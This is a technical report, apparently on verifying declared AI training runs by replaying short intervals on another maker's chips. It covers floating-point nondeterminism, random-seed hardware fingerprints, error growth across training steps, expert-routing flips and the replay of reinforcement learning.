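The exponentials are another source of differences. The IEEE 754 standard lets makers approximate functions such as $2^x$. Nvidia's chips have special circuits for powers of 2, reciprocals and reciprocal square roots. Cankaya found that the results from these circuits can be up to two steps in the last digit away from the correctly rounded answer. The results are the same every time, so a verifier with another Nvidia chip of the same model would get them too. An Ascend chip computes these functions with its own circuits and libraries, so its results may differ.

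### Atomic additions in the backward pass

In the backward pass, many threads (parallel strands of a program) have to add to the same total, a problem that inference mostly lacks. This happens because many tokens read the same data from one earlier token in the forward pass, and all of them then contribute to that token's gradient.

The quick solution is atomic addition. Each thread adds its contribution as soon as it is ready, and the hardware prevents two additions from interfering. The order of the additions depends on timing, which varies with memory traffic and the chip's temperature, so running the same program twice on the same chip can give different results.

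Some kernels are nondeterministic, meaning that the same input can give different outputs. In inference, Cankaya found this only in some kernels that unpack weights stored as integers. It is much more common in training. All four attention implementations that PyTorch lists have a deterministic forward pass, but the three fast ones have a nondeterministic backward pass by default. PyTorch has a setting that enforces determinism, but in its warn-only mode those three still use their nondeterministic code. A prover's statement that it had "deterministic algorithms" switched on would therefore not be enough to show that its run was deterministic.

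Huawei's *Enabling Deterministic Computing* says that threads running out of step can change the order of addition on its Ascend chips as well as on GPUs. Huawei offers a deterministic setting, but it runs somewhat slower.

If the prover trained with atomic additions, it can't reproduce its own checkpoints exactly, even on the original machines, so no verifier could hold it to a bit-exact standard.

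### Adding gradients across chips

In a large run, each group of chips processes part of the batch and computes its own gradient. The chips then add their gradients together, in an operation called all-reduce, before the optimizer updates the weights. With four gradients, a ring passes a running total from chip to chip:

$$((g_1 + g_2) + g_3) + g_4$$

A tree adds them in pairs:

$$(g_1 + g_2) + (g_3 + g_4)$$

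Two different addition trees can both be correct and still round differently. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a debugging tool that ByteDance uses to compare training runs bit by bit. To make two runs comparable, they fix NCCL's algorithm, its network layout and the way it groups gradients into chunks. They treat runs with different addition trees as different configurations and advise against comparing them.

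HCCL, Huawei's communication library, leaves determinism off by default. Huawei's *HCCL_DETERMINISTIC* page describes two other settings. One makes repeated runs match, and the stricter one also keeps the order of addition the same throughout the data. Both slow the system down, and Huawei recommends the stricter one for inference. On Huawei's A3 servers, the result also depends on which processor does the adding. In one mode the sums are deterministic whatever the setting, so the prover has to declare the mode as well as the setting.

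The verifier's cluster will also be smaller than the prover's. It is unlikely to have a GPU for each of China Telecom's 8,192 Ascend cards. Each GPU would have to do the work of several cards in turn, and the verifier would have to add the partial gradients in the order that the prover's network used. Splitting a single layer across a different number of chips also changes the order of addition. OpGuard can avoid this by doing the layer's arithmetic without splitting it, but that gives an exact match only if the other run used the same arithmetic.

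### How large the differences are

Cankaya's experiments are the best available evidence of how much each cause matters. They ran standard inference software on various Nvidia GPUs, mostly with texts of about 10,000 tokens, and left the determinism settings off.

Repeated runs on the same chip model, with the same software, number format and division of work across chips, matched in every bit unless a kernel used atomic addition. This held even for A100 cards rented from two different cloud companies. So small manufacturing differences between cards don't seem to matter, and a verifier with the right model of chip wouldn't need the prover's own cards.

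Changing the software had a much larger effect. Cankaya compared the hidden states of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model under different versions of CUDA. A hidden state is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model, and the measure was the size of the difference relative to the size of the state:

$$\frac{\lVert h - h' \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

The states differed by 1% to 5% between CUDA 11.8 and 12.1, on the same type of GPU with the same weights. Cankaya attributes this to changes in the kernels that cuBLAS contains and selects. There was no difference between CUDA 12.8 and 12.9 in the 29 layers sampled.

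For comparison, rounding a number to BF16 changes it by at most about 0.4%. The differences grew as they passed through the layers in a single forward pass, before any training step could propagate them further.

Cankaya gives a rough ranking of the causes, from largest to smallest:

1. the number format, including how the software compresses the weights
2. the attention implementation
3. the model of chip
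4. other factors, such as the batch size and how the work is split across chips

The effects roughly added up: each time Cankaya corrected one mismatch in a software model of the GPU, the remaining error shrank.

The chip ranks below the attention software, but all the chips compared came from Nvidia and ran closely related libraries. Moving from Nvidia to Ascend changes both the chip and the attention implementation, and also the number format if the run used one of Huawei's own. The ranking doesn't measure the combined effect of these changes, but it suggests that a verifier should start by matching formats and attention algorithms as closely as it can. VeOmni's *Precision Analysis and Troubleshooting Guide*, written for engineers who move training between GPUs and Ascend chips, likewise advises checking software versions and settings on both sides.

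### The same seed on different chips

Training also uses random numbers, most importantly for the initial weights. A generator produces them from a seed, and the same seed is supposed to give the same numbers. PyTorch's documentation warns that the numbers may differ between a CPU and a GPU, and it doesn't guarantee a match across platforms. They can also differ between two Nvidia GPUs.

Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, explains why. PyTorch fills a large matrix with many threads at once. Each thread has its own sequence of random numbers, fixed by the seed. If there are $T$ threads, thread 0 fills positions 0, $T$, $2T$ and so on, thread 1 fills positions 1, $T+1$, $2T+1$, and the rest follow the same pattern. The value of $T$ depends on the chip, because PyTorch uses 2,048 threads for each of its processing units:

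| Chip | Processing units | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, H200, H800 (Hopper) | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 (Blackwell) | 152 | 311,296 |

On a B200, position 300,000 in a weight matrix gets the first random number from thread 300,000. An H100 has already used every thread once by that position, so it takes the second number from thread 29,664. The first 270,336 positions match on the two chips, but all later ones get their numbers from different places in the random sequences. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that is about 98% of the entries. The two models therefore start from unrelated weights, and rounding does not cause the difference.

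These patterns survive training well enough to identify the chip. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (November 2026) looked for them in published models. Some weights barely change during training, such as those for words that never appear in the data, and many others remain weakly related to their starting values. The researchers searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and thread layout for the one that best matched these traces. Six recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper.

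The evidence for the mechanism is strong. In all 24 cases where a developer had disclosed its hardware, the method's result matched the disclosure. For two of the six models, the researchers also confirmed the match on real Blackwell chips. In a search of that size, the best match produced by chance should reach about 8 standard deviations, while the strongest evidence for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations.

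When the researchers limited an AMD MI300X to 148 or 152 of its processing units, it reproduced the layouts from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the layout depends on the number of units and not on who made the chip. Some values still differed, because AMD and Nvidia chips do one of the calculations slightly differently. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the researchers found 377 values where the two makers' results differed. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 of them and AMD's in none.

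The method identifies the chip that created the initial weights, but a prover could then train on a different chip. The prover could also hide the origin of the weights by generating them on a CPU.

For replay, the prover should save the initial weights as a checkpoint at step 0, because a seed alone isn't enough to reproduce them. Some training software already supports this. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* guide describes a "seed checkpoint" that every process in a run loads, so that they all start from the same weights.

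The same applies to random numbers later in the run. A saved generator state from an Ascend chip may be useless on an Nvidia GPU. The prover should save the order of the training data as an explicit list. If the run used dropout, which switches off random parts of the model, or stochastic rounding, the verifier also needs those random choices. Storing them all could take a lot of space, so a better solution is a generator that computes each number from the seed, the step and the position in the matrix. Its output then doesn't depend on the number of threads.

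The seed is still worth declaring, because a saved list of starting weights doesn't prove that they were random, which Baker and colleagues' constraints require. PyTorch's generator, Philox, uses only integer arithmetic, which has no rounding, so a verifier who knows the seed and the thread layout can reproduce its output on any machine. The verifier can then convert the output into weights and check them against the saved ones, allowing for small differences from the conversion. For an Ascend run, the prover would also have to disclose how Huawei's software generates and distributes random numbers.

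### DeepSeek's deterministic kernels

A developer can avoid much of the variation on its own chips by writing kernels that always add in the same order. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes doing this for two models, one with 1.6 trillion parameters and one with 284 billion. The kernels are deterministic and also batch-invariant, meaning a token's result doesn't depend on the size of its batch or its place in it. DeepSeek wanted training and later use of the models to match bit for bit, mainly to make debugging easier.

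DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own matrix library and gave up split-K in most cases. It then tuned the new kernels until they matched or beat the usual split-K version in most major scenarios. One small multiplication still needed split-K to run fast. Its kernel writes out each partial sum separately, and another kernel adds them in a fixed order.

DeepSeek needed two attention kernels for generating text. One handles each text within a single processing unit, which is efficient when there are enough texts to fill the chip. The other spreads each text over several units, and is used for the last few texts, which would otherwise leave most of the chip idle. DeepSeek designed the second kernel to add numbers in exactly the same order as the first.

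DeepSeek removed atomic additions from attention in the backward pass. Each processing unit keeps its own running total, and the software adds the totals in a fixed order at the end. DeepSeek-V4 divides parts of its network into "experts" and sends each token to only a few of them. Chips that sent data to the same expert used to write to shared memory in an unpredictable order. The new software sets the order in advance and gives each chip its own space in memory.

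DeepSeek describes the slowdown as minimal overall and negligible for attention during text generation, but gives no figure for training. The slowdown was larger in earlier work. According to Cankaya, the batch-invariant kernels in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reduced throughput by about 20%. Much of DeepSeek's improvement came from expert engineering, which a smaller developer might not be able to repeat.

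Batch invariance also has a drawback for a verifier. With ordinary kernels, extra texts in a batch can change the numerical results, which might expose work that the prover didn't declare. Cankaya points out that batch-invariant kernels remove this clue.

DeepSeek's deterministic kernels appear to be for Nvidia chips only, since its account of them mentions only Nvidia's libraries and hardware features. DeepSeek did test a different component, which overlaps communication with computation, on both Nvidia and Huawei's Ascend chips. vLLM-Ascend, which adapts the vLLM inference engine to Ascend chips, has done some similar work by adding batch-invariant versions of a few operations. Those are for running finished models, but training would also need a deterministic backward pass.

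### Why two deterministic chips still disagree

Even if both sides used kernels that give the same answer every time, the prover's Ascend chips and the verifier's Nvidia GPUs could still disagree. If the Nvidia kernel always added 16,777,216, 0, 1 and 1 from left to right, it would always return 16,777,216. If the Ascend kernel always added the first two numbers, then the last two, and then the two sums, it would always return 16,777,218.

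Two chips can agree exactly only if they follow the same rules for every rounding. CUB, Nvidia's library for operations such as long sums, has one setting that guarantees the same result on repeated runs of the same GPU and another that guarantees it across different GPUs. The second setting requires a special method of accumulation. Software can use such a method for sums it controls, but it can't change the order or the rounding inside a matrix unit. Results from Ascend and Nvidia chips would therefore still differ even if tiles, fusion and gradient order matched perfectly.

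A verifier has much more trouble locating faults when correct runs don't match exactly. In one ByteDance run on more than a thousand GPUs, a faulty kernel occasionally corrupted a few rows of gradients. The loss differed from that of a correct run by only about 0.00001 when the two first diverged, and experts spent five days looking for the cause without finding it. OpGuard, which compares runs bit for bit, can find the first operation where two such runs disagree. Zhou and colleagues say that teams have also used it across GPUs and other kinds of accelerator, but its comparison depends on both runs following the same precision rules and adding in the same order. If the matrix units round differently, honest runs can disagree from the first multiplication, and the fault would be one mismatch among many.

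Determinism is still useful to a verifier. Zhou and colleagues report that Google designed PaLM's training so that resuming from any checkpoint gave bit-identical results. A prover with such a system could repeat a disputed interval on its own chips, with inspectors watching, and would have no excuse for a mismatch. On the verifier's chips, determinism removes the random part of the difference. If both runs are deterministic, a replay from the same checkpoint differs from the declared result by the same amount each time, so the tolerance has to cover only that amount.

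## How a rounding difference grows over many training steps

When a verifier loads the prover's checkpoint, both runs start from identical weights. After one step on different chips, the weights differ slightly. The next step adds new rounding differences and can also shrink or enlarge the existing difference.

### The error-growth formula

Let $W_t$ be the prover's weights after step $t$, and $W'_t$ the verifier's. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, which sets the size of the updates, the two runs follow

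$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta \nabla L(W_t)$$

$$W'_{t+1} = W'_t - \eta \nabla L(W'_t) + r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the new rounding difference from that step. Both runs use the same batch, so subtracting the first line from the second gives the difference $d = W' - W$ at the next step:

$$d_{t+1} = d_t - \eta\left(\nabla L(W'_t) - \nabla L(W_t)\right) + r_t$$

If $d_t$ is small, the gap between the two gradients is roughly $H_t d_t$. $H_t$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it describes how the gradient changes when the weights move. This gives the linear approximation

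$$d_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta H_t)\, d_t + r_t$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, derive the same factor, $I - \eta H$, for a small change to the weights.

What happens to the difference depends on how the loss curves in its direction. If the curvature in some direction is $h$, each step multiplies that part of the difference by $1 - \eta h$. With a learning rate of 0.1:

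| Curvature $h$ | Factor per step | Effect on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | Halves |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | Shrinks by 1% |
| 0 | 1 | Persists |
| −0.1 | 1.01 | Grows by 1% |
| 25 | −1.5 | Grows by half and changes sign |

Where the loss curves gently upward, both runs move toward the same minimum and the difference between them shrinks. Where the curvature is negative, the runs move in different directions and the difference grows. Where the loss curves upward very sharply, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side, so the difference also grows.

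A made-up example gives a feel for the numbers. Measure the difference as a fraction of the size of the weights, and suppose each step adds 10⁻⁶. That would happen if a step moved the weights by 0.01% of their size and the two chips' gradients differed by 1%. If the existing difference also grows by a fraction $g$ per step, and all the errors point the same way, the total after $n$ steps is

$$d_n = 10^{-6} \times \frac{(1+g)^n - 1}{g}$$

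| Existing difference | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Grows by 1% per step | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | about 2 |
| Stays the same | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| Shrinks by 1% per step | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

If each step shrinks the existing difference, the difference settles near 10⁻⁴, where each step removes as much as it adds. When steps amplify the difference instead, the linear approximation predicts that it reaches about 2 by step 1,000. Two unrelated sets of weights of the same size are only about 1.4 apart on this scale, so the approximation must have failed well before then.

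Real training follows this pattern only partly. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) reports a clear exponential phase in a small network, lasting about 30 epochs (passes through the training data). Growth also seems to be normal at useful learning rates. In *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026), the learning rates that reached 90% accuracy fastest were those at which differences grew from nearly every starting point. But when Kwok and colleagues tracked an image classifier throughout training, the distance did not grow exponentially. A verifier therefore can't measure the growth over ten steps and extrapolate to ten thousand.

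### Adam and low-precision weights

The formula assumes that a small change in the gradient makes a small change in the update. Adam can break that assumption, because it divides its running average of the gradient, $m$, by the square root of its running average of the squared gradient, $v$:

$$\text{update} = -\eta\, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$, often 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. At the first step, after Adam's standard correction for having seen only one gradient, the ratio is close to +1 or −1 for almost any gradient, even a very small one. Suppose the true gradient for some weight is nearly zero, and one chip computes +10⁻⁶ while the other computes −10⁻⁶. With a learning rate of 0.0003, plain gradient descent would move the two copies of the weight 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ apart. Adam would move them 6 × 10⁻⁴ apart, a million times as far.

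This extreme case occurs only at the start of training, because a replay from a later checkpoint starts with the prover's running averages, which dampen any single error. Later in training, Adam still enlarges errors in weights whose gradients are consistently small. Muon, the optimizer China Telecom's lab used, probably has a similar effect, because it boosts each update in the directions where the update is weakest.

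Kwok and colleagues found that an image classifier was less stable when trained with Adam than with plain gradient descent. They suggest this is because Adam leads training into more sharply curved regions of the loss surface, so their result doesn't confirm that Adam's division is the cause.

Low-precision storage creates a different kind of jump, because two nearly equal weights can fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. In BF16, adding 0.00390 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1, while adding 0.00391 gives 1.0078125. More often, two nearly equal weights round to the same value and the difference disappears. Developers usually keep the main copy of the weights in FP32, which makes these jumps far smaller.

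### Expert choices that flip

Rounding differences can have a more abrupt effect in mixture-of-experts models. A small part of the network called the router picks the experts with the highest scores for each token. If two experts score 0.30001 and 0.30000, a rounding difference of 0.00002 in one score can change which expert is picked. The token then passes through different weights, and the backward pass updates a different expert.

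*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how often two programs running the same model, one to generate text and the other to train, picked different experts. The model picks four experts per token in each of 24 layers. On average, the programs picked different sets in 3.69 layers per token, and only 8.0% of tokens had the same experts in every layer.

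Tokens with more flips had larger differences in the model's output scores. The standard deviation of those differences was 0.240 for tokens with no flips and 0.457 for tokens with at least seven. The flips may not have caused the whole increase, because a larger numerical difference also makes a flip more likely.

A better test is to force both programs to use the same experts. *Relax* (2026) describes recording a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's expert choices during text generation and reusing them in training. This reduced the mismatch in the probabilities of the generated tokens by about 38%, so flips account for much of the mismatch, but most of it has other causes. In *miniTE* (2026), which uses the 4-bit NVFP4 format, the outputs of the experts' first matrix multiplication still differed by 4% to 61% after the researchers matched the expert choices.

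A verifier could use the same trick by asking the prover to record its expert choices. For a model with 24 layers and four choices in each, the record takes about 96 bytes per token, or about 38 gigabytes for 100 steps of 4 million tokens each. Since a prover could use false choices to steer the training, the verifier should follow a recorded choice only where its own router gives the experts nearly equal scores, and treat any other disagreement as suspicious.

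### Experiments with tiny changes

A tiny change can make a training run produce a different model. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer image classifier twice with every source of randomness fixed. In the second run they changed one starting weight by one bit, the smallest change that FP32 allows. The accuracy of the two models differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three.

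Both models ended up with about 90% accuracy, but they were different models. Across 100 runs with different one-bit changes, pairs of finished models disagreed on 10.6% of the test images. When the researchers varied all the sources of randomness together, including the starting weights and the order of the data, the disagreement rate was 10.7%. A small language model behaved the same way, but a one-bit change barely altered the training of linear models. Adding a single hidden layer made training unstable.

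Kwok and colleagues tested when in training this sensitivity occurs. They trained two copies of a 20-layer image classifier on identical data with deterministic software, changing one copy slightly at a chosen step. They then measured the loss along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. If the loss rises partway along the line, the runs have settled in separate low-loss regions. At the start of training, changing a single weight by much less than the usual hardware noise produced such a rise. After about 125 steps, or 0.5% of training, the same kind of change had much less effect. By the halfway point, only changes as large as 10% of the initial weights produced a rise.

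This seems encouraging for anyone replaying the later part of a run, with two qualifications. First, Kwok and colleagues made one change and then trained both copies identically, whereas a replay on another chip adds new errors at every step. Summers and Dinneen tested something closer to that by training models identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs and then letting the random sources vary. The finished models varied nearly as much as if those sources had varied from the start. Second, two runs can be in the same valley and still have weights that differ by far more than rounding.

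More training doesn't always make a model more stable. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned language models from different checkpoints, the models with the most pretraining were sometimes the least stable.

The closest evidence for large language models comes from faulty hardware. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they sometimes produced wrong results without warning. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same 32-layer language model on both. The software was fully deterministic and the healthy machines produced bit-identical results, so any difference within a pair came from the faults.

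When Ma and colleagues compared training on faulty and healthy machines, the loss curves were nearly identical, but the weights drifted steadily apart. One faulty machine matched its healthy partner exactly until step 450, then drifted away quickly. The faults varied enormously in frequency and size, yet on most machines the weights drifted at a similar rate. Ma and colleagues conclude that a fault mostly just starts the drift, and that the shape of the loss surface then determines its speed. Rounding differences between chips are more regular than hardware faults, but they could start a drift in the same way.

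*TrainSDC* (2026), another study of hardware faults, notes that some errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and do lasting damage. It also notes that the largest immediate error isn't always the most harmful. This is consistent with the linear approximation, in which an error's effect depends on its direction as well as its size.

### Why the verifier replays short intervals

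If a verifier repeated a whole run on its own chips and compared the final weights, it could learn very little from a large distance, because the prover might have added forbidden data or might have been honest and rounded differently at step 1. In Kwok and colleagues' experiments, the distance between the two copies followed almost the same curve whether the initial change was large or small. The verifier could instead compare losses, as engineers do when they move training to another maker's chips, but it would miss the kind of drift that Ma and colleagues saw.

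By contrast, Srivastava and colleagues found an average distance of only 1.1 between models trained on different Nvidia GPUs, compared with 133.2 between models trained on the same data in a different order. So a verifier might spot a crude deception even after a full run. But their models were small and trained in FP32, and all the GPUs came from one maker. A prover could also cheat much more subtly than by reshuffling all its data.

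Short replays avoid most of the problem because each one starts from the prover's declared checkpoint, which resets the difference to zero. In the made-up example with 1% growth, the difference after 100 steps is 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ whether the interval starts at step 1,000 or step 90,000. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher et al., 2026) relies on this in a scheme for checking scientific work. It rejects repeating a run from a new random start and comparing the weights, and instead replays stretches of a few steps from saved states. Rounding and growth can still vary over the run, and *OVIG* (Su, Yao et al., 2026) found that honest gradient differences shrink after early training.

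When the verifier resets by loading the prover's checkpoint, it also loads any changes the prover secretly made in earlier intervals. A prover could push the weights slightly in a chosen direction in every interval, staying within the tolerance each time, and the pushes would add up.

### Interval length and storage

Shorter intervals need more checkpoints. For China Telecom's 285-billion-parameter model, the weights and one running average per weight take up about 2.3 terabytes in FP32. If the run lasted 100,000 steps, a round number chosen for illustration, the storage would be:

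| Steps per interval | Checkpoints | Storage | Honest difference with 1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 230 petabytes | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 | 10,000 | 23 petabytes | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2.3 petabytes | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 | 100 | 230 terabytes | Formula no longer valid |

Su and colleagues calculated the trade-off for a much smaller job, fine-tuning 25 million parameters of a Qwen model for a million steps. Lengthening the interval from 1 step to 2,000 cut storage from 90.60 tebibytes to 46.48 gibibytes. It also cut the time to check 5% of the run from 337 hours to under 5, because the verifiers spent less time loading and authenticating checkpoints. Su and colleagues warn that longer intervals may need a looser limit to avoid rejecting honest work.

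The prover can delete some checkpoints before training ends. In Nguyen and colleagues' scheme, it publishes a combined hash of an epoch's checkpoints, and a random draw then selects the intervals to check. The prover keeps the checkpoints for those intervals and deletes the rest. This reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17, though only in tests on tiny models with up to 500,000 parameters. Pretraining a language model often takes only about one pass through the data, so the two sides would have to make the draws after a fixed number of steps rather than after each epoch. They would also have to hide how many draws remain, or the prover could cheat after the last one.

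A prover with a fully deterministic system could store fewer full checkpoints by saving one every 1,000 steps and publishing a hash of the training state every 10 steps. If the verifier picked steps 4,310 to 4,320, the prover would rerun its training from step 4,000 and hand over the states at those two steps, and the verifier would use the published hashes to confirm that they matched the originals. Hashing the 2.3-terabyte state is manageable when 8,192 chips share the work, since each handles less than 300 megabytes. The prover would need to keep some of its original chips and software available for as long as the verifier could request a rerun.

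### Replaying reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the data is fixed in advance. In reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model after pretraining, the model writes its own training data. It generates answers, a program or another model gives each answer a reward, and the update makes well-rewarded answers more likely. In the simplest version, which *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) uses as an example, an answer $a$ with reward $R(a)$ changes the weights by

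$$\eta\, R(a)\, \nabla \log \pi_W(a)$$

where $\pi_W(a)$ is the probability that the model with weights $W$ gives that answer.

When a model generates its own training data, a rounding difference can change that data. To pick a token, the software draws a random number and compares it with the model's probabilities. Suppose the software picks "yes" if the number is below a limit and "no" otherwise, and both runs draw 0.59995. If the original chip computes a limit of 0.6000 and the verifier's chip computes 0.5999, the original run gets "yes" and the verifier gets "no". The rest of the answer then follows from a different word, the reward may change from 1 to 0, and the next update moves the weights in a different direction. If rounding had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing each token, about 63% of 1,000-token answers would contain at least one change.

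If the verifier regenerated the answers, its run would diverge from the prover's almost at once. The prover can prevent this by saving the answers and rewards, so that the verifier can treat them as fixed data. Replaying the updates is then about as hard as replaying pretraining.

The verifier still has to check that the model wrote those answers, because a prover could pass off forbidden training text as the model's output. The verifier can feed each saved answer through the model and compute the probability of every token, given the saved tokens before it. Errors don't build up from token to token this way, and reading a text takes much less time than generating it. If the prover also declared its random numbers, the verifier can check that each one leads to the saved token, except where the number falls very close to the boundary between two tokens.

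No one seems to have published experiments on replaying reinforcement learning across different makers' chips. But developers already have a milder version of the problem, since they usually generate answers with one program and train with another. Their fixes add to what a prover must declare. According to *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025), training may weight each token by the ratio of the two programs' probabilities for it. The verifier would then need the original probabilities as well as the text. Some developers also reuse the expert choices from text generation during training. *Router Drift Control* (2026) shows that this produces a different gradient than letting the current model choose its own experts, so the verifier has to know which method the prover used.

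*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) reports that switching from BF16 to FP16, which has eight times finer spacing between values, made reinforcement learning more stable, including for mixture-of-experts models. The same switch might make a run easier to replay on another chip, but the experiments didn't test that.

Some rewards are also hard to reproduce for reasons unrelated to rounding. If a model searches the web during training, the pages it saw may have changed by the time of the replay. The prover would have to save those pages too, and the verifier would have little way to confirm that they were genuine.

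## What happens when one model is trained on two makers' chips

Moving a training program from one maker's chips to another's produces the same rounding differences that a verifier faces. Engineers usually check the move by training on both kinds of chip and comparing the loss at each step. In the published comparisons, the losses nearly match. That is good evidence that both kinds of chip train the model about equally well, but weak evidence about which data, code or steps produced a particular set of weights.

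### Loss curves on two kinds of chip

*Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest design. The researchers trained two language models, LLaMA-8B and Qwen2-7B, for 500 steps in three ways: on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, on eight AMD MI325X GPUs, and on all 16 together. In the mixed runs, each maker's chips held some of the layers (for LLaMA-8B, 15 on AMD and 17 on Nvidia), so every token passed through both makers' chips. A prover with such a cluster would have to declare which layers ran on which chips.

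The three loss curves closely overlapped for both models. Hu and colleagues conclude that mixed training is numerically correct and behaves like training on one maker's chips. But they don't say how large the gap between the curves was, and a fairly large gap can be hard to see on a chart. A LLaMA model with random weights starts at a loss of about 12, so on a chart of the whole run, a gap of 0.05 would be hardly wider than the line. Hu and colleagues also don't report the batch size. The mixed runs had twice as many copies of the model working in parallel, so their batches may have been larger.

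In *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the Ling Team at the Chinese lab Inclusion AI compared the loss of Ling-flash-2.0, a mixture-of-experts model with 103 billion parameters, on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs and on non-Hopper GPUs. The team normally trains on Hopper GPUs but sometimes uses other chips. The difference in loss fluctuated around zero throughout, and its mean stayed within one-thousandth. If that is an absolute difference in loss, one version gave the correct next token about 0.1% more probability than the other on average.

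This is a close match, but both sets of chips may come from the same maker. The Ling Team doesn't name the other GPUs, which could be another generation of Nvidia chips. The mean difference could also be near zero without close agreement at each step, because differences of +0.01 and −0.01 cancel out. The comparison also began without the optimizer's stored values, and their absence helped push up the loss during the first 1,000 steps. A replay would start from the full training state, including those values.

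Huawei has made a comparison using its own Ascend chips. *MindVL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training framework the researchers built for models that handle both images and text. They first ran hundreds of identical inputs through the new framework and a reference version of the code. The average difference was within 0.005, in both absolute and relative terms. They then compared loss curves with two frameworks from the Nvidia ecosystem, Llama-Factory and Pai-Megatron-Patch, on COCO, a public image set. The training settings were the same, but each framework loaded the data differently. The curves followed very similar trends, and the researchers considered the small gaps acceptable because of the different data loading.

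As a further check, the researchers gave an older Ascend framework the same data loader as the new one and trained with both on a different dataset. The two curves then overlapped almost perfectly, but both frameworks were built for Ascend chips, so the test didn't compare different makers' chips.

Chen and colleagues come closest to a cross-maker result when they compare finished models. Models trained with Llama-Factory and with the Ascend framework scored within 1.5 points of each other on general benchmarks. However, both may have been trained on Ascend chips, because Llama-Factory increasingly supports Ascend too, and Chen and colleagues don't state which chips they ran it on.

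Some developers check only that training on the new chips doesn't break down. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes fine-tuning DeepSeek-V4-Flash for 800 steps on 128 Ascend 910C chips. The loss fell to about 0.079, and the run had no skipped steps or invalid numbers. The test used only Ascend chips, so it doesn't show how far a GPU run would have differed. Even a repeat on the same chips might not match exactly, because one of the kernels the team wrote for DeepSeek-V4 can use atomic additions.

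### A mistake in weight decay

Two loss curves can differ for reasons other than rounding. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from China Telecom and Huawei, which trained the TeleChat3 models on Ascend chips. Before launching a large mixture-of-experts run on thousands of chips, the engineers found that the loss diverged substantially between two hardware platforms. The report doesn't name the second platform or give the losses.

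Their procedure for such cases begins by making everything except the platform equal. That includes the vocabulary, the model's design, the training settings, the starting weights, the number formats, the data preparation and the settings for determinism. (They also check single operations against tolerances of their own.) If the runs still disagree, the engineers narrow down the cause:

1. They train a tiny model on a single chip and check that the initial loss, the forward pass and the backward pass match.
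2. They gradually add chips, split the work across them and enlarge the model until the mismatch returns.
3. They save intermediate values on both platforms and compare the activations, gradients and optimizer values to see where the runs part.

The timing of the mismatch helps locate the fault. If the first loss differs a lot, the fault is usually in the forward pass. If the runs diverge only after the first backward pass, the fault is more likely in the gradients or the optimizer.

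In this case the first loss matched, so the forward pass was correct, but the backward pass didn't match. Using saved values and logs, the engineers traced the mismatch to weight decay, which the two frameworks applied differently. Once they fixed this, the loss curves matched and full-scale training could go ahead.

Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step, to keep them from growing too large:

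$$W_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,W_t + u_t$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay and $u_t$ is the rest of the update. The first loss can't reveal a mistake in this formula, because the chips compute that loss before they update any weights.

Liu and colleagues don't explain how the two frameworks differed. Perhaps one program exempts certain weights from decay, such as those in normalization layers, while the other doesn't. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay strength of 0.1, decay shrinks a weight by 3 × 10⁻⁵ of its size per step. After 1,000 steps the weight would be about 3% smaller, if nothing else moved it. In the made-up example of error growth, rounding added 10⁻⁶ per step. The porting mistake would add 30 times as much, always in the same direction.

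An honest prover could therefore fail a replay because of a mistake in translating its program. The verifier has to find and fix the mistake rather than widen the tolerance, because a tolerance wide enough to cover the mistake would also allow a lot of cheating.

That is harder for a verifier than it was for China Telecom, whose engineers could save intermediate values on both platforms. A prover might refuse to hand over such values, or blame a real violation on the verifier's translation. The prover might even suggest a "fix" that adds its undeclared change to the verifier's program. A sensible rule would be to accept a correction only if it follows from the code the prover declared at the start.

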